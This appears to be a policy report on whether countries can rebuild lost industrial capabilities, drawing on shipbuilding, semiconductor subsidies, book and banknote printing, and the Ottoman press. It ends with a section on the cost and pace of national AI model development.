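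RAND's home-build premium is the closest thing to that missing comparison, and it favours buying abroad. At a premium of 35%, nine frigates built at home cost about as much as 12 from a foreign yard. The foreign ships might also arrive sooner, because an exporter with a running production line has already made its first-of-class mistakes. RAND found the wider economic benefits of building at home unclear, although supporters often point to jobs. The Strategist's *Naval shipbuilding* acknowledges this finding while defending the industry. The estimate is limited because RAND compared Australia with foreign benchmarks rather than rival bids for the same ship, and because the premium applies to an industry that had worked in bursts.

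The best argument for paying the premium is control. A country that builds its own ships can modify them when a threat changes and repair them in a war, when foreign yards may be serving their own navies first. The vaccine export bans of 2021 showed that this worry is reasonable. Some ships, such as submarines armed with nuclear missiles, are also not for sale, so Britain has to build its own if it wants them, and orders for attack submarines help keep the yard in business.

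Canada has taken a different approach to submarines, buying them abroad and contracting out their maintenance. Its four current boats are second-hand British ones, and in July 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney named a German-Norwegian partnership as the preferred bidder for the next fleet. That month the government also extended Babcock Canada's contract to service the current boats, for C$1.1 billion over six years (The Canadian Press, *Babcock's in-service contract for Victoria subs extended 6 years*, 2026).

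Most of the money also goes to servicing. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Cost of Canadian Surface Combatants to hit $306 billion* (2022) estimates that developing and building Canada's new destroyers will account for a little more than a quarter of their total cost over 65 years. A state that buys its ships abroad can still keep the engineers who understand, repair and upgrade them, and in a war it may need those engineers before it needs a yard that can build a new hull.

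## Subsidised returns to an industry: semiconductors

The best chipmakers bring in a new manufacturing process every two or three years, whereas a navy may build the same class of ship for twenty. A country that wants to return to leading-edge chipmaking therefore has to catch up with producers who are still improving. It also has to win customers, because chip designers can send their orders abroad. Since 2020 Japan, the United States and the European Union have all put public money into returning to leading-edge production, and some of the subsidised plants are now running.

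### How chipmakers learn

A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern or add material. After hundreds of steps, the plant tests the wafer and cuts it into chips. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the switches that do the computing, onto each chip. The industry labels each generation of process in nanometres, although the number no longer measures any part of the chip. The newest chips in mass production are labelled 2-nanometre. A new fab costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024).

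Yield is the share of chips that work. A speck of dust or a slightly misplaced layer can ruin a chip, and a wafer costs nearly the same to process however many good chips come out of it. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a product's life, and that with experience the figure can fall below 10%. That improvement cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth of what it was. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that costs fell because engineers worked on raising yields, and not simply because output grew. Some of what the engineers learned applied only to the site where they had developed the process, so a company lost part of it when it moved the process to another plant.

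Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost records, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. On average, costs fell by 20% each time a firm's experience doubled. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimated a 22% fall for other kinds of chips, using prices that buyers reported between 2004 and 2019.

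The 22% estimate depends on how much chipmakers learn from foreign rivals. The estimate is 4.5% if producers learn only from their own output of the same product. It rises to 12% if they also learn from their other products, and to 22% if they also learn from producers abroad. Latecomers such as China started at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan had. Goldberg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the latecomers had already learned from the leaders, but acknowledge that early subsidies could explain some of the low prices.

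A chipmaker learns much more from a wafer it makes than from one a rival makes, about three times as much in the older study and seven times in the newer one. But the rest of the world makes so many more wafers that rivals' output may add more to its learning overall. Irwin and Klenow also found that firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. This fits poorly with the idea of an industrial commons, in which neighbours should have an advantage. Neither study can show how the knowledge spreads. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that it spreads through toolmakers, which sell to chipmakers everywhere, and through designers that order chips from several countries.

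Suppose a newcomer has made a twentieth as many wafers of a given type as the only other producer. Goldberg and colleagues' estimates suggest that its running cost per wafer would be about 1.8 times the leader's if it can learn from the leader, and about 2.9 times if it cannot. In the historical part of the study, they found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this helps explain why decades of Chinese subsidies had not brought China to the frontier.

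It is less clear how much of what a chipmaker learns carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found weak carry-over in two generations of memory chips and none in the other five. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found pervasive carry-over in another type of memory chip. If little carries over, each new generation gives newcomers a fresh chance, but if a lot does, a country falls further behind with each generation it misses.

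### How far production fell

The United States made 50% of the world's integrated circuits in 1982, Japan 30% and Western Europe 17%, according to OECD figures in Phenomenal World's *The Eurochip* (2023). Japan's share of the chip market reached about 50% later that decade and is now below 10%, according to Reuters, cited in *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The American semiconductor industry's association estimates that the US share of the world's manufacturing capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. The EU's share was about 9% in 2020.

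These figures mix output, sales and capacity, so they show the direction of change better than its size. A region's share can also fall while its capacity grows. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but Asian capacity grew faster. American companies still design many of the most valuable chips and have them made in Taiwan.

Japan and Europe lost the ability to make the most advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data. By the early 2020s Japan's best logic lines made chips at about 40 nanometres, many generations behind the most advanced. But Japan still makes half of the world's silicon wafers, and both Japan and Europe make large numbers of simpler chips, so both have an existing industry to build on.

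### Inviting TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's leading maker of chips designed by other companies. Japan, the United States and Germany have all paid it to build plants on their territory.

TSMC's plant at Kumamoto, in southern Japan, was the quickest. Construction began in April 2022 and mass production in December 2024, 32 months later. The government offered up to 476 billion yen in subsidies, and Sony, Denso and Toyota took minority stakes. The plant uses 12- to 28-nanometre processes, which TSMC had introduced in Taiwan about a decade earlier and which are good enough for the chips in cameras and cars.

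The company took on a harder task in Arizona. It announced the plant in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment, but mass production of 4-nanometre chips began in late 2024. Many observers had predicted that the plant would fail because chipmaking depends so heavily on experience, and Goldberg (2024) noted that its progress challenged that view. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that yield in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that if a producer moves its own people along with the process, it can avoid most of the loss that Hatch and Mowery found.

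TSMC trained about 600 American engineers in Taiwan, many for a year or more, and in 2024 roughly half of its 2,200 staff in Arizona had come from Taiwan. In Kumamoto, TSMC and Sony both lent experienced staff. Britain's submarine yard had similarly recovered with help from an American builder.

The cost premium turned out smaller than expected. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had said that chips made in the United States would cost 50% more. In July 2025 Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, put the premium for chips from Arizona at between 5 and 20%. Customers pay that premium after the American government has contributed $6.6 billion in grants, as well as tax credits, so the full cost of making chips there is higher than the premium suggests.

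Germany's plant, in Dresden, is still under construction. TSMC owns 70%, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. Germany is providing €5 billion, about half the investment. TSMC announced the project in August 2023 and planned to start production by the end of 2027, using the same process generations as in Kumamoto.

### Starting a new company in Japan

Japan is also trying to get back to the leading edge with a new company. Eight firms, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido. Rapidus licensed the process from IBM, which had shown a 2-nanometre test chip in 2021 but gave up its own chip plants in 2015. IBM could therefore teach Rapidus how to make the transistors, but had no experience of producing them in volume. Rapidus sent more than a hundred engineers to IBM's research site in New York State to learn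 the process.

Nearly all of Rapidus's money is public. By June 2026 the Japanese government had provided 2.6 trillion yen (roughly $16 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). The company's share capital was 425 billion yen, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026), and private investors had supplied only about 175 billion yen of it.

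Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025. By July 2026 it had a working prototype and about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). In October it named 17 partners that will help customers design chips. Reuters quoted an executive at a potential customer who feared that a company that moved its orders to Rapidus could not return to TSMC if Rapidus failed. An analyst in the same article was more hopeful, because small buyers often cannot get capacity at TSMC.

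Rapidus had planned to issue two process design kits, the rules and models customers need to design chips that its plant can make, and to begin producing both standard and high-performance AI chips between October 2027 and March 2028. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the company kept that date for standard chips but postponed high-performance AI chips to the financial year beginning in April 2028 or later. The company blamed customers' rising demands. Japan's Nikkei newspaper, as summarized in 凤凰网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), also reported problems with stable production and slow progress on the small memory cells inside the chips.

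According to the same report, TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips reliably for Apple since summer 2026. If Rapidus keeps to its new dates, its standard chips will arrive more than a year after TSMC's, and its AI chips nearly two years after or more. That would still be a remarkable recovery for a country that was many generations behind. But Rapidus has not yet sold a chip, and a government official told Reuters that it would take ten years to know whether the project had succeeded.

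Rapidus also has less time than Taiwan, its most successful predecessor. It is trying to skip in five years the many process generations that Taiwan worked through over four decades. In the 1970s the Taiwanese government licensed an old process from the American firm RCA, ran it in a public pilot plant and moved gradually to newer ones. TSMC grew out of that work in 1987 and overtook Intel in about 2018.

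### Paying an established company

Intel never stopped making advanced chips. It led the industry until long delays to its 10-nanometre process let TSMC pass it. The American government promised Intel nearly $8 billion in grants in 2024 and converted much of its support into a stake of about 10% in August 2025. That October Intel began mass-producing chips in Arizona with 18A, its competitor to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, though it said yields were still too low for normal profits.

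Intel can still develop new processes, but it could lose this ability without enough orders. In July 2025 the company warned that it might pause or abandon the generation after 18A if it could not find a large outside customer. A process costs billions to develop, and sales of Intel's own products may no longer cover the cost.

Germany tried to attract the same company. In 2022 Intel announced two leading-edge plants at Magdeburg, and the government later offered €9.9 billion towards an investment of about €30 billion. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a plant in Poland. Intel's new chief executive said the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Germany had not yet paid the subsidy, so the main loss was time. Intel's plant in Ireland was already running, and Intel told the EU's auditors that it had begun mass production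 there on its Intel 4 and Intel 3 processes.

Europe had already tried supporting established companies in the 1980s. Twelve large electronics firms designed ESPRIT, a joint European research programme, and won more than 80% of its first contracts, according to Phenomenal World. They were sheltered from competition for research money, much as the Jones Act shelters American shipyards from competition. Siemens and Philips aimed a separate project at a memory chip that was already a mass-produced standard by 1986. Siemens later left another joint programme to work with IBM and Toshiba, and the European Commission could do little about it. The money helped the firms that became STMicroelectronics, Infineon and NXP, which remain important makers of simpler chips, but it did not end Europe's dependence on imports.

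### Europe's 20% target

The EU's 2022 Chips Act, a package of subsidies and other measures, aimed to raise the EU's share of the world market from 9.8% in 2022 to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) judged this target "very unlikely" to be met and cited a forecast of 11.7%. A 2013 strategy had also failed to stop the decline in the EU's share, and the Commission had not fully analysed why before it wrote the Chips Act.

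The auditors found that there was too little money and that it was spread too thinly. The Chips Act was supposed to mobilize at least €86 billion by 2030, half of it private. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, had estimated that a 20% share would require about €251 billion, nearly three times as much. The Commission directly manages only about 5% of the €86 billion and cannot coordinate what national governments spend. Of the 13 innovative plants that might qualify for state aid, only two would make chips below 5 nanometres, and the chipmaker had put both on hold. A fab takes four to five years to build, so one approved in 2025 might not start production until 2030.

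heise online's *European chip production* notes that the 11.7% forecast is older than Intel's decision to put Magdeburg on hold, and that the true figure could be lower. But the share is a poor measure of what Europe can make. A footnote to the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace the Act, explains that its figure for the EU's share counts only companies with headquarters in the EU, and includes their sales of equipment and design tools. By that measure, Intel's Irish plant and TSMC's majority stake in Dresden add nothing, while ASML's machines count in full. A government could therefore host several excellent fabs without getting any closer to its target.

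The new proposal, from June 2026, puts more weight on creating demand for European chips. It also includes a leading-edge plant that could begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. TSMC will probably have introduced at least one more generation by then.

### Keeping one narrow strength

The Netherlands kept one part of the industry and became indispensable in it. In 1984 the electronics company Philips helped to found ASML, which makes lithography machines. Philips closed its advanced memory research after a crisis in the early 1990s and later sold its chip business. ASML is now the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all depend on them.

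This took decades of work and a lot of foreign help. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung paid towards ASML's research and bought shares in it. A German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors, and an American company that ASML bought in 2013 developed the light source. The American parts let the US government influence where ASML can sell.

Keeping this strength costs much less than building fabs. When ASML hinted in 2024 that it might expand abroad, the Dutch government and its partners promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, a quarter of what Germany had offered Intel. However, having ASML does not let the Netherlands supply its own carmakers with chips in a shortage. It gives the country bargaining power, which works only if other governments care about losing access to the machines. Such a strength is also hard to pick in advance. In the 1980s, European governments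 paid more attention to memory chips than to ASML, then a small company.

### What came back

Whether these projects count as "rebuilt" depends on which of the three standards is used. The last column adds another test, which is who can develop the process that will replace the current one.

| Project | Working product | Competitive cost | Leading edge | Next process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kumamoto | Since December 2024 | Unclear without subsidies | No | TSMC, in Taiwan |
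| TSMC, Arizona | Since late 2024 | Close, with subsidies | One generation behind at the start | TSMC, in Taiwan |
| TSMC, Dresden | Planned for late 2027 | Unknown | No | TSMC, in Taiwan |
| Rapidus | Prototype only | Unknown | Planned, one to two years late | Rapidus, so far with IBM |
| Intel, United States | Never stopped | Not yet | Close | Intel, if it finds customers |
| Intel, Magdeburg | Cancelled | None | None | None |

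Inviting TSMC has brought back the ability to operate a modern plant, faster and more cheaply than many people expected, but not the ability to develop the next process. TSMC does most of that work in Taiwan, where its engineers can test an idea on nearby production lines, and the Taiwanese government restricts the company from taking its newest process abroad. Ireland has hosted Intel's chipmaking since the early 1990s and has gained a skilled workforce, but no Irish company develops leading-edge processes. Many countries that want to relearn process engineering probably need to host a foreign chipmaker, because the craft depends on daily contact with a factory, but Ireland's experience suggests that hosting is not enough.

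Critics of hosting argue that a plant that depends on a foreign owner gives the host little security. The owner decides what to make and when to invest, and can leave once its obligations end. Governments can reduce this risk by contract. Japan requires the plants it subsidises to stay in production for at least ten years. From 2028, EU rules will let the Commission require some subsidised plants to prioritise urgent orders in a crisis.

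Legal control of a plant may still not be enough, as the Netherlands found with Nexperia. The company has plants in Germany and Britain that make simple chips for cars, but it has a Chinese owner and sends most of its chips to China for packaging. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took power over the company's decisions because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China then blocked exports of the finished chips, and European carmakers ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

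But a nationally owned plant would not be independent either. Rapidus relies on IBM's process, ASML's machines and American design software, and the European Court of Auditors considers complete autonomy in chips impossible. A more useful question is how long a plant could keep working if its foreign partner withdrew. If Taiwan were cut off, TSMC's engineers in Kumamoto would still have their machines and a process that has barely changed for years. They would need chemicals, spare parts and perhaps advice from headquarters, but not the next generation of process technology. A leading-edge plant would be much harder to run alone.

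For many middle powers, those older processes matter most in a shortage. When German car production fell to 1975 levels after the pandemic, carmakers were mostly waiting for cheap, mature chips, which plants like those in Kumamoto and Dresden can make. Hosting such plants is therefore reasonable insurance for a country with a large car industry. It offers much less protection to a country worried about AI chips. The EU, for example, still buys almost all of its most advanced chips from the United States and Asia.

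## Trade and historical records: printing

Chipmaking is hard partly because the process keeps changing and companies guard it. Printing has neither problem, since presses are for sale and the basic methods are decades old or more. A country that struggles to bring printing back must be short of something else, such as workers, suppliers or buyers.

The evidence comes from trade news, job statistics and historians' work. Many of the people who speak to the trade press have a commercial interest in what they say.

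### Book printing in the United States

American publishers have for years relied on China for cheap printing in large quantities, according to *Book sales are steady, but tariffs are on publishers' minds* (Italie, 2019). This work includes picture books, Bibles and books that need a lot of hand assembly. Some Asian printers grew by adding one task after another, as contractors in the computer industry did. Wai Man, a Hong Kong company, began as a bindery in 1973, later took on printing and now specialises in Bibles and other books, its managing director told Publishers Weekly in 2025.

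By 2018 the remaining American plants could not meet demand in a good year for book sales. Publishers' hardcover revenue rose 3.5% in the first ten months, and printers ran short of paper and staff, according to WRAL's *Bottleneck at Printers Has Derailed Some Holiday Book Sales*. Edwards Brothers Malloy, one of the largest independent book and journal printers, had closed that summer, and Inside Higher Ed reported that the disruption to university presses continued into 2019. Michael Cader, who writes the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, concluded at the end of 2018 that tight capacity was now normal (quoted in Friedman, *Changes in the US printing market*).

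The pandemic then raised demand for books while ports, warehouses and paper suppliers were struggling (Mayer, 2021). Printing jobs fell anyway. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Persons engaged in production* (2023) counts 430,000 people working in American printing in 2019 and 386,000 in both 2020 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Printing and Related Support Activities* (2024, 2026), which measures employment differently, shows a 7% drop from 365,800 in March 2024 to 340,400 in April 2026. These figures cover every kind of printing, so they are only a rough guide to books, which employ perhaps one printing worker in twenty.

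Recruitment is part of the problem. Rich Letchinger, an executive at the book printer Worzalla, wrote in Publishers Weekly in 2023 that the company was struggling to replace a retiring generation of craftspeople. He argued that automation would not solve this because few book printers remain and their margins are too thin to repay the cost. Letchinger was lobbying for more immigration, but WhatTheyThink's *Commercial Printing Employees* also lists the lack of a ready pool of younger workers among the reasons for the earlier decline in jobs.

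### Tariffs that mostly missed the books

Tariffs on Chinese goods were a weak test of whether tariffs could bring printing work back to the United States, because most imported books escaped them. During Donald Trump's first term, publishers won an exemption for Bibles and other religious books. They also got the rate on children's books cut from 15% to 7.5%, and the government later suspended the remaining tariff, according to Publishers Weekly. Other Chinese books remained subject to the first-term tariffs. The emergency tariffs of 2025 exempted most books.

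American printers had less protection from tariffs on the materials they buy. In 2023 the United States imported $1.82 billion of uncoated paper, some of it for books, and 67% came from Canada. Domestic supply was also shrinking because many mills had switched from book paper to packaging such as cardboard. Allison Belan, who heads the Book Industry Study Group, a trade body, told Ocasio (2026), in *85 jobs cut as printing company leaves Long Island*, that book paper prices had risen twice in the past year and that tariffs had made imports more expensive and less predictable. The policy therefore raised American printers' costs while leaving much of their foreign competition alone. Smithers' *More than 1,000 US printing companies could be lost*, a 2025 market research forecast, estimated that tariffs could shrink the American printing market by a further 6.4% by 2030, and found that the country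 could not make enough printing paper, ink and plates in the short term.

Printers and publishers disagreed in 2025 about whether American plants could take over the work done in China. Printers said they had added capacity. Publishing executives replied that nobody could really compete with Chinese printers on Bibles and some other books, and that American capacity for deluxe hardcovers was growing but limited. One publisher expected the new tariffs to add about $1 to the price of each hardcover. Samuel Chung, who runs a Chinese printing firm, told Publishers Weekly that American publishers were considering moving a mass-market product to Asia because of rising prices and a lack of capacity at home. Chung wanted the contract, but he had little reason to make up the shortage.

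Even printers in neighbouring trades cannot easily switch to books. When tariffs hit Chinese packaging printers, some tried to enter book manufacturing. An executive at C&C Offset, an established book printer, said the newcomers lacked the skills and equipment and so could compete only on price. This is a rival's opinion, but it fits the idea that tacit knowledge matters even in an old trade.

### One jacket printer and one paper mill

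Disruptions in 2026 showed how little slack the American printing industry had. In July Coral Graphic Services, which printed covers and dust jackets at Hicksville, New York, began laying off 85 of its 95 workers. Publishers Lunch reported that the company had to leave its building because it had been sold. By the autumn, publishers were delaying new books and shops were struggling to restock old ones. A reporter interviewed in Marketplace's *How one printing plant closure caused a book publishing meltdown* (2026) traced these problems mainly to Coral. Shelf Awareness' *Holiday Hum* (2026) quotes the head of the American Booksellers Association, who also listed other causes, including labour shortages, fuel costs, new tariffs on Canada and the collapse of a large book wholesaler. Some publishers warned one Florida bookshop that reprints could easily take four to six weeks. A shop in Massachusetts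 was carrying 13% more stock than a year earlier, and its owner expected to have guessed wrong on some titles.

Bethany Press, a book printer for 29 years, closed after the mill that made its main papers cut book-paper output by about half. The company looked for other suppliers but still faced a supply gap of four to five weeks, which it told customers had made closure unavoidable, according to Printing Impressions' *Bethany Press Announces Permanent Closure* (2026). It still had presses, staff and orders. A healthier firm might have survived the gap, so the mill's decision was probably not the only cause.

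Some signs are more hopeful. The Book Manufacturers' Institute, a trade body, had 112 members in late 2025, its highest number in more than ten years, according to Publishers Weekly's *A calm confidence marks book manufacturers annual meeting* (2025). But that figure counts companies, and it can rise even if the number of presses falls. Ingram, a wholesaler that also prints single copies on demand, has opened a site in Oregon. Its system makes covers as well as pages, so it can fill in when a specialist supplier fails.

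Printers still knew how to make dust jackets, but they no longer had spare capacity, and no publisher had much reason to pay for it alone. Pisano and Shih's industrial commons can evidently erode in a simple trade as well as in electronics.

### Banknotes in Norway and Denmark

Two Scandinavian central banks gave up printing on purpose, and have had far less trouble.

Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, printed its own notes for 190 years. In the 1990s its printing works tried to fill spare capacity with foreign orders and won a few large contracts, but the bank decided taking such orders was not its job. In 2002 it chose to close the works, which printed their last note in February 2007, according to Ravnsborg-Gjertsen and Sporastøyl, in *Norges Bank's Printing Works*. The works employed over 140 people in 1985 and just over twenty at the end. Norges Bank (2006) explained that small volumes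 and the cost of new technology would make domestic production unprofitable. It expected to save about NOK 10 million a year, then a little over €1 million.

Norges Bank signed contracts with two foreign printers, De La Rue in Britain and Oberthur in France, partly so that it would have a second supplier in an emergency. It kept control of the design and the quality and security requirements. The first 50-krone notes printed abroad were ready in 2010 and were virtually identical to the old ones apart from a letter in the serial number, according to the bank's *Norwegian 50-krone notes printed abroad put into circulation*.

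An episode from the Second World War suggests that this was an achievement. In 1942 the Norwegian resistance smuggled genuine printing plates from the works to London in a sack of charcoal. A professional printer there used them to make NOK 20 million in notes, but he had no access to the people who normally used the plates, and the exiled government judged the notes too imperfect for the resistance to risk using.

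Norway had also brought production home once before. In the 1860s the bank had a London firm print a new series because it wanted better paper and more modern methods. It soon began buying equipment and moving the work back in stages, and by 1891 it was doing all the printing itself, though English engravers still made the original designs for the plates. The move took about 25 years, and the London firm kept working throughout, so the bank always had a supply of notes while it learned.

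Denmark closed its banknote printing works in 2016. The central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank (2014), attributed the decision to falling demand for new notes and expected to save 100 million kroner, about €13 million, by 2020. It said it would keep its expertise in banknotes and outsource only production. It signed with Oberthur in 2018, and with De La Rue in July 2026 for a new series due from 2028. It still inspects production at the foreign plants, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *The cash supply*.

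Under Danmarks Nationalbank's *Tender for a contract on the production of Danish banknotes, new series* (2026), the bank supplies a finished design, proof prints and detailed specifications, and the printer must have particular equipment, including presses for the raised ink that people can feel on a note. When the contract ends, the printer must keep producing notes for a flexible period so that a successor can take over. The tender estimates the contract's value at €59 million over up to eight years, or a little over one euro per Dane per year.

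Neither bank has reopened its works, and Denmark sought a new outside contract when its old one ran out. In Norway, the historian Francis Sejersted questioned giving up the production of national symbols to save "small sums", according to Banknote News' *Norway to outsource note printing in 2007*. His objection was about symbolism, and nothing in the record since suggests that either country has run short of notes. The savings were modest, however, and the figures are the banks' own forecasts.

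### The Ottoman press

In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III authorised the first press to print in Turkish for Muslim readers. İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, ran it in Istanbul from 1729 to 1742. The sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing in his decree and expected books to become numerous, but they did not. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, calls the venture a kind of accident in an environment that was not ready for it. Printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century.

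A lack of machines did not cause the delay in Muslim printing in the Ottoman Empire. Jewish printers were working in Thessaloniki by 1493, and Armenians who had learned the trade in Italy opened a press in Istanbul in 1567, according to Ekinci. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, concluded that the surviving sources do not support the older explanation for the delay, that two sultans had banned printing. Schwartz traced this claim to early modern European writers. Ottomans adopted it in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians then accepted it as fact.

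Others think there may have been a narrower rule. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) mentions the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that one early report refers only to restrictions on non-Muslims who printed in the language of the ruling Muslims. A 2004 thesis, *Early Muslim Printing*, holds that Muslims could not print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800, though it rejects the idea that Islam was simply a barrier to printing. The absence of documents does not prove that no sultan issued a ban.

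The dispute over a ban matters less here because, even if there was one, the decree of 1727 lifted it for non-religious books, and the press still lapsed. Permission and equipment did not create enough steady buyers. *Early Muslim Printing* attributes the later success partly to lithography, a method invented in the 1790s that let printers reproduce handwriting, which suited readers who valued calligraphy. The case is weak evidence on causes, because it involves a single press, and war, politics and literacy all changed in the meantime. But it resembles Rapidus's position in Japan, where the government has paid for a plant before anyone has ordered in volume.

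### Making and checking

It cost Denmark and Norway little to stop printing banknotes because they had several sellers to choose from and could judge the goods. Five companies could qualify to bid for Denmark's latest contract. Mitchell reports in *Tenders, Contracts and MOUs* that when the Mint of Finland, which made Danish coins, was about to close, Denmark held a tender and moved to the Spanish mint. Banknotes can also be stored. Denmark closed its works in 2016 and did not expect French-printed notes in circulation until 2020, so it must have relied on stock in the meantime. By contrast, vaccine buyers in 2021 had few sellers and no stock.

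American publishers can also choose among printers and know exactly what to ask for, but they can't stockpile a bestseller before they know it will sell. A cheap printer on another continent works well for a planned picture book but is too slow for an urgent reprint. For such orders, buyers need some capacity nearby, even if it costs more per copy.

The skill to specify and check a product can therefore outlast the factory, but it needs practice too. Danish staff inspect notes regularly, which should maintain their skill at checking. They design a new series far less often. The current one dates from 2009 and its successor arrives in 2028. In 2024 the bank hired Crane Currency, a banknote company, to design and specify the new notes (Mitchell, *De La Rue Wins Contract to Print Denmark’s New Series*). The bank says it was deeply involved, but eight years after the works closed, it was buying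 in part of the expertise it had meant to keep. Britain's submarine designers similarly lost skills between classes. Banknotes are also much easier to check than AI models, because a buyer can write down and measure nearly everything that matters about a note.

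## Measurements of AI development: how far the factory evidence carries over

Some newcomers have caught up faster in AI than others did in steel or chips, and they can download part of what they need for free. They caught up even though the leading AI model changes several times a year, while a banknote design can last for decades. That pace makes AI look like a very hard field for a country to re-enter.

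### What a returning country could download

A shipyard that restarts has to find its old drawings, whereas the basic design of large language models, the transformer, has been public since 2017, and developers have published many later improvements. A country returning to AI development could also start from a finished open-weight model. Adapting one to a national language or a particular job costs single-digit millions of dollars, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

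How useful this is depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on the same index to the day the open-weight model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

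Other tests give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar method to hacking and security tasks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure is probably closer to what users would notice, because developers can tune models to public tests.

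These lags measure how old the capabilities are that a country could download today, not how long it would need to build such a model itself. Moonshot, for example, had been working for more than three years when it got within 64 days of the leader. Downloading also depends on someone continuing to publish open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to assume that politics could change the availability of any open model, and to keep their own copies of the weights.

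### Newcomers and the people they hired

Several companies founded in 2023 came close to the frontier within about two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147 on Epoch AI's index, level with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By comparison, restarted American aircraft lines took about three years to deliver their first plane, and South Korea's POSCO took about twelve to reach the top of the steel industry.

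Mistral, in Paris, shows how a newcomer can come close to the leading models and then fall behind. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded it in spring 2023, and it released its first model that September. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, its Mixtral model of December 2023 seemed to be closing in on GPT-4, but OpenAI's next two models pulled far ahead.

Mistral's founders gained their expertise at larger developers, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI. This fits the finding from German universities that losing scientists did more lasting damage than losing buildings. Research staff are also a major expense, which Epoch AI estimated at 29 to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, compared with 47 to 67% for hardware.

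A country can therefore regain know-how by hiring researchers, and lose it when they are hired away. If a government closes a national laboratory, its researchers can join a foreign developer within weeks, and getting them back may take more than money. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that top researchers would not join a project built around Mistral or the Canadian company Cohere, because many see them as failed players. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This may help middle powers, though the figure does not show how many stayed there.

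### What the leaders spend

The cost of training a leading language model is growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The computing power used in training is growing faster, by a factor of five a year, but chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, which offsets some of the increase. An older Epoch AI estimate, which starts in 2016, put cost growth at a factor of 2.4 a year, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. A range of 2 to 3.5 covers both estimates.

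These figures cover only the final training run. Leicht points out that developers also need computing power for experiments, for further training after the main run, and for running their own coding agents. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure was $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate about 90 times higher. Some of that pays for serving customers, which a national project would need to do much less of.

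Leicht estimates that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. Chips and data centres would take $275 to 300 billion of this. Leicht warns that the numbers could be off by a lot, but is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which suggests that Leicht's total is not absurd.

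### Coming back after three years

Suppose a national laboratory trains a leading model for $100 million and then closes. If the cost of training a leading model doubles every year, it will reach $800 million after three years. If the cost increases 3.5-fold every year, it will reach about $4.3 billion.

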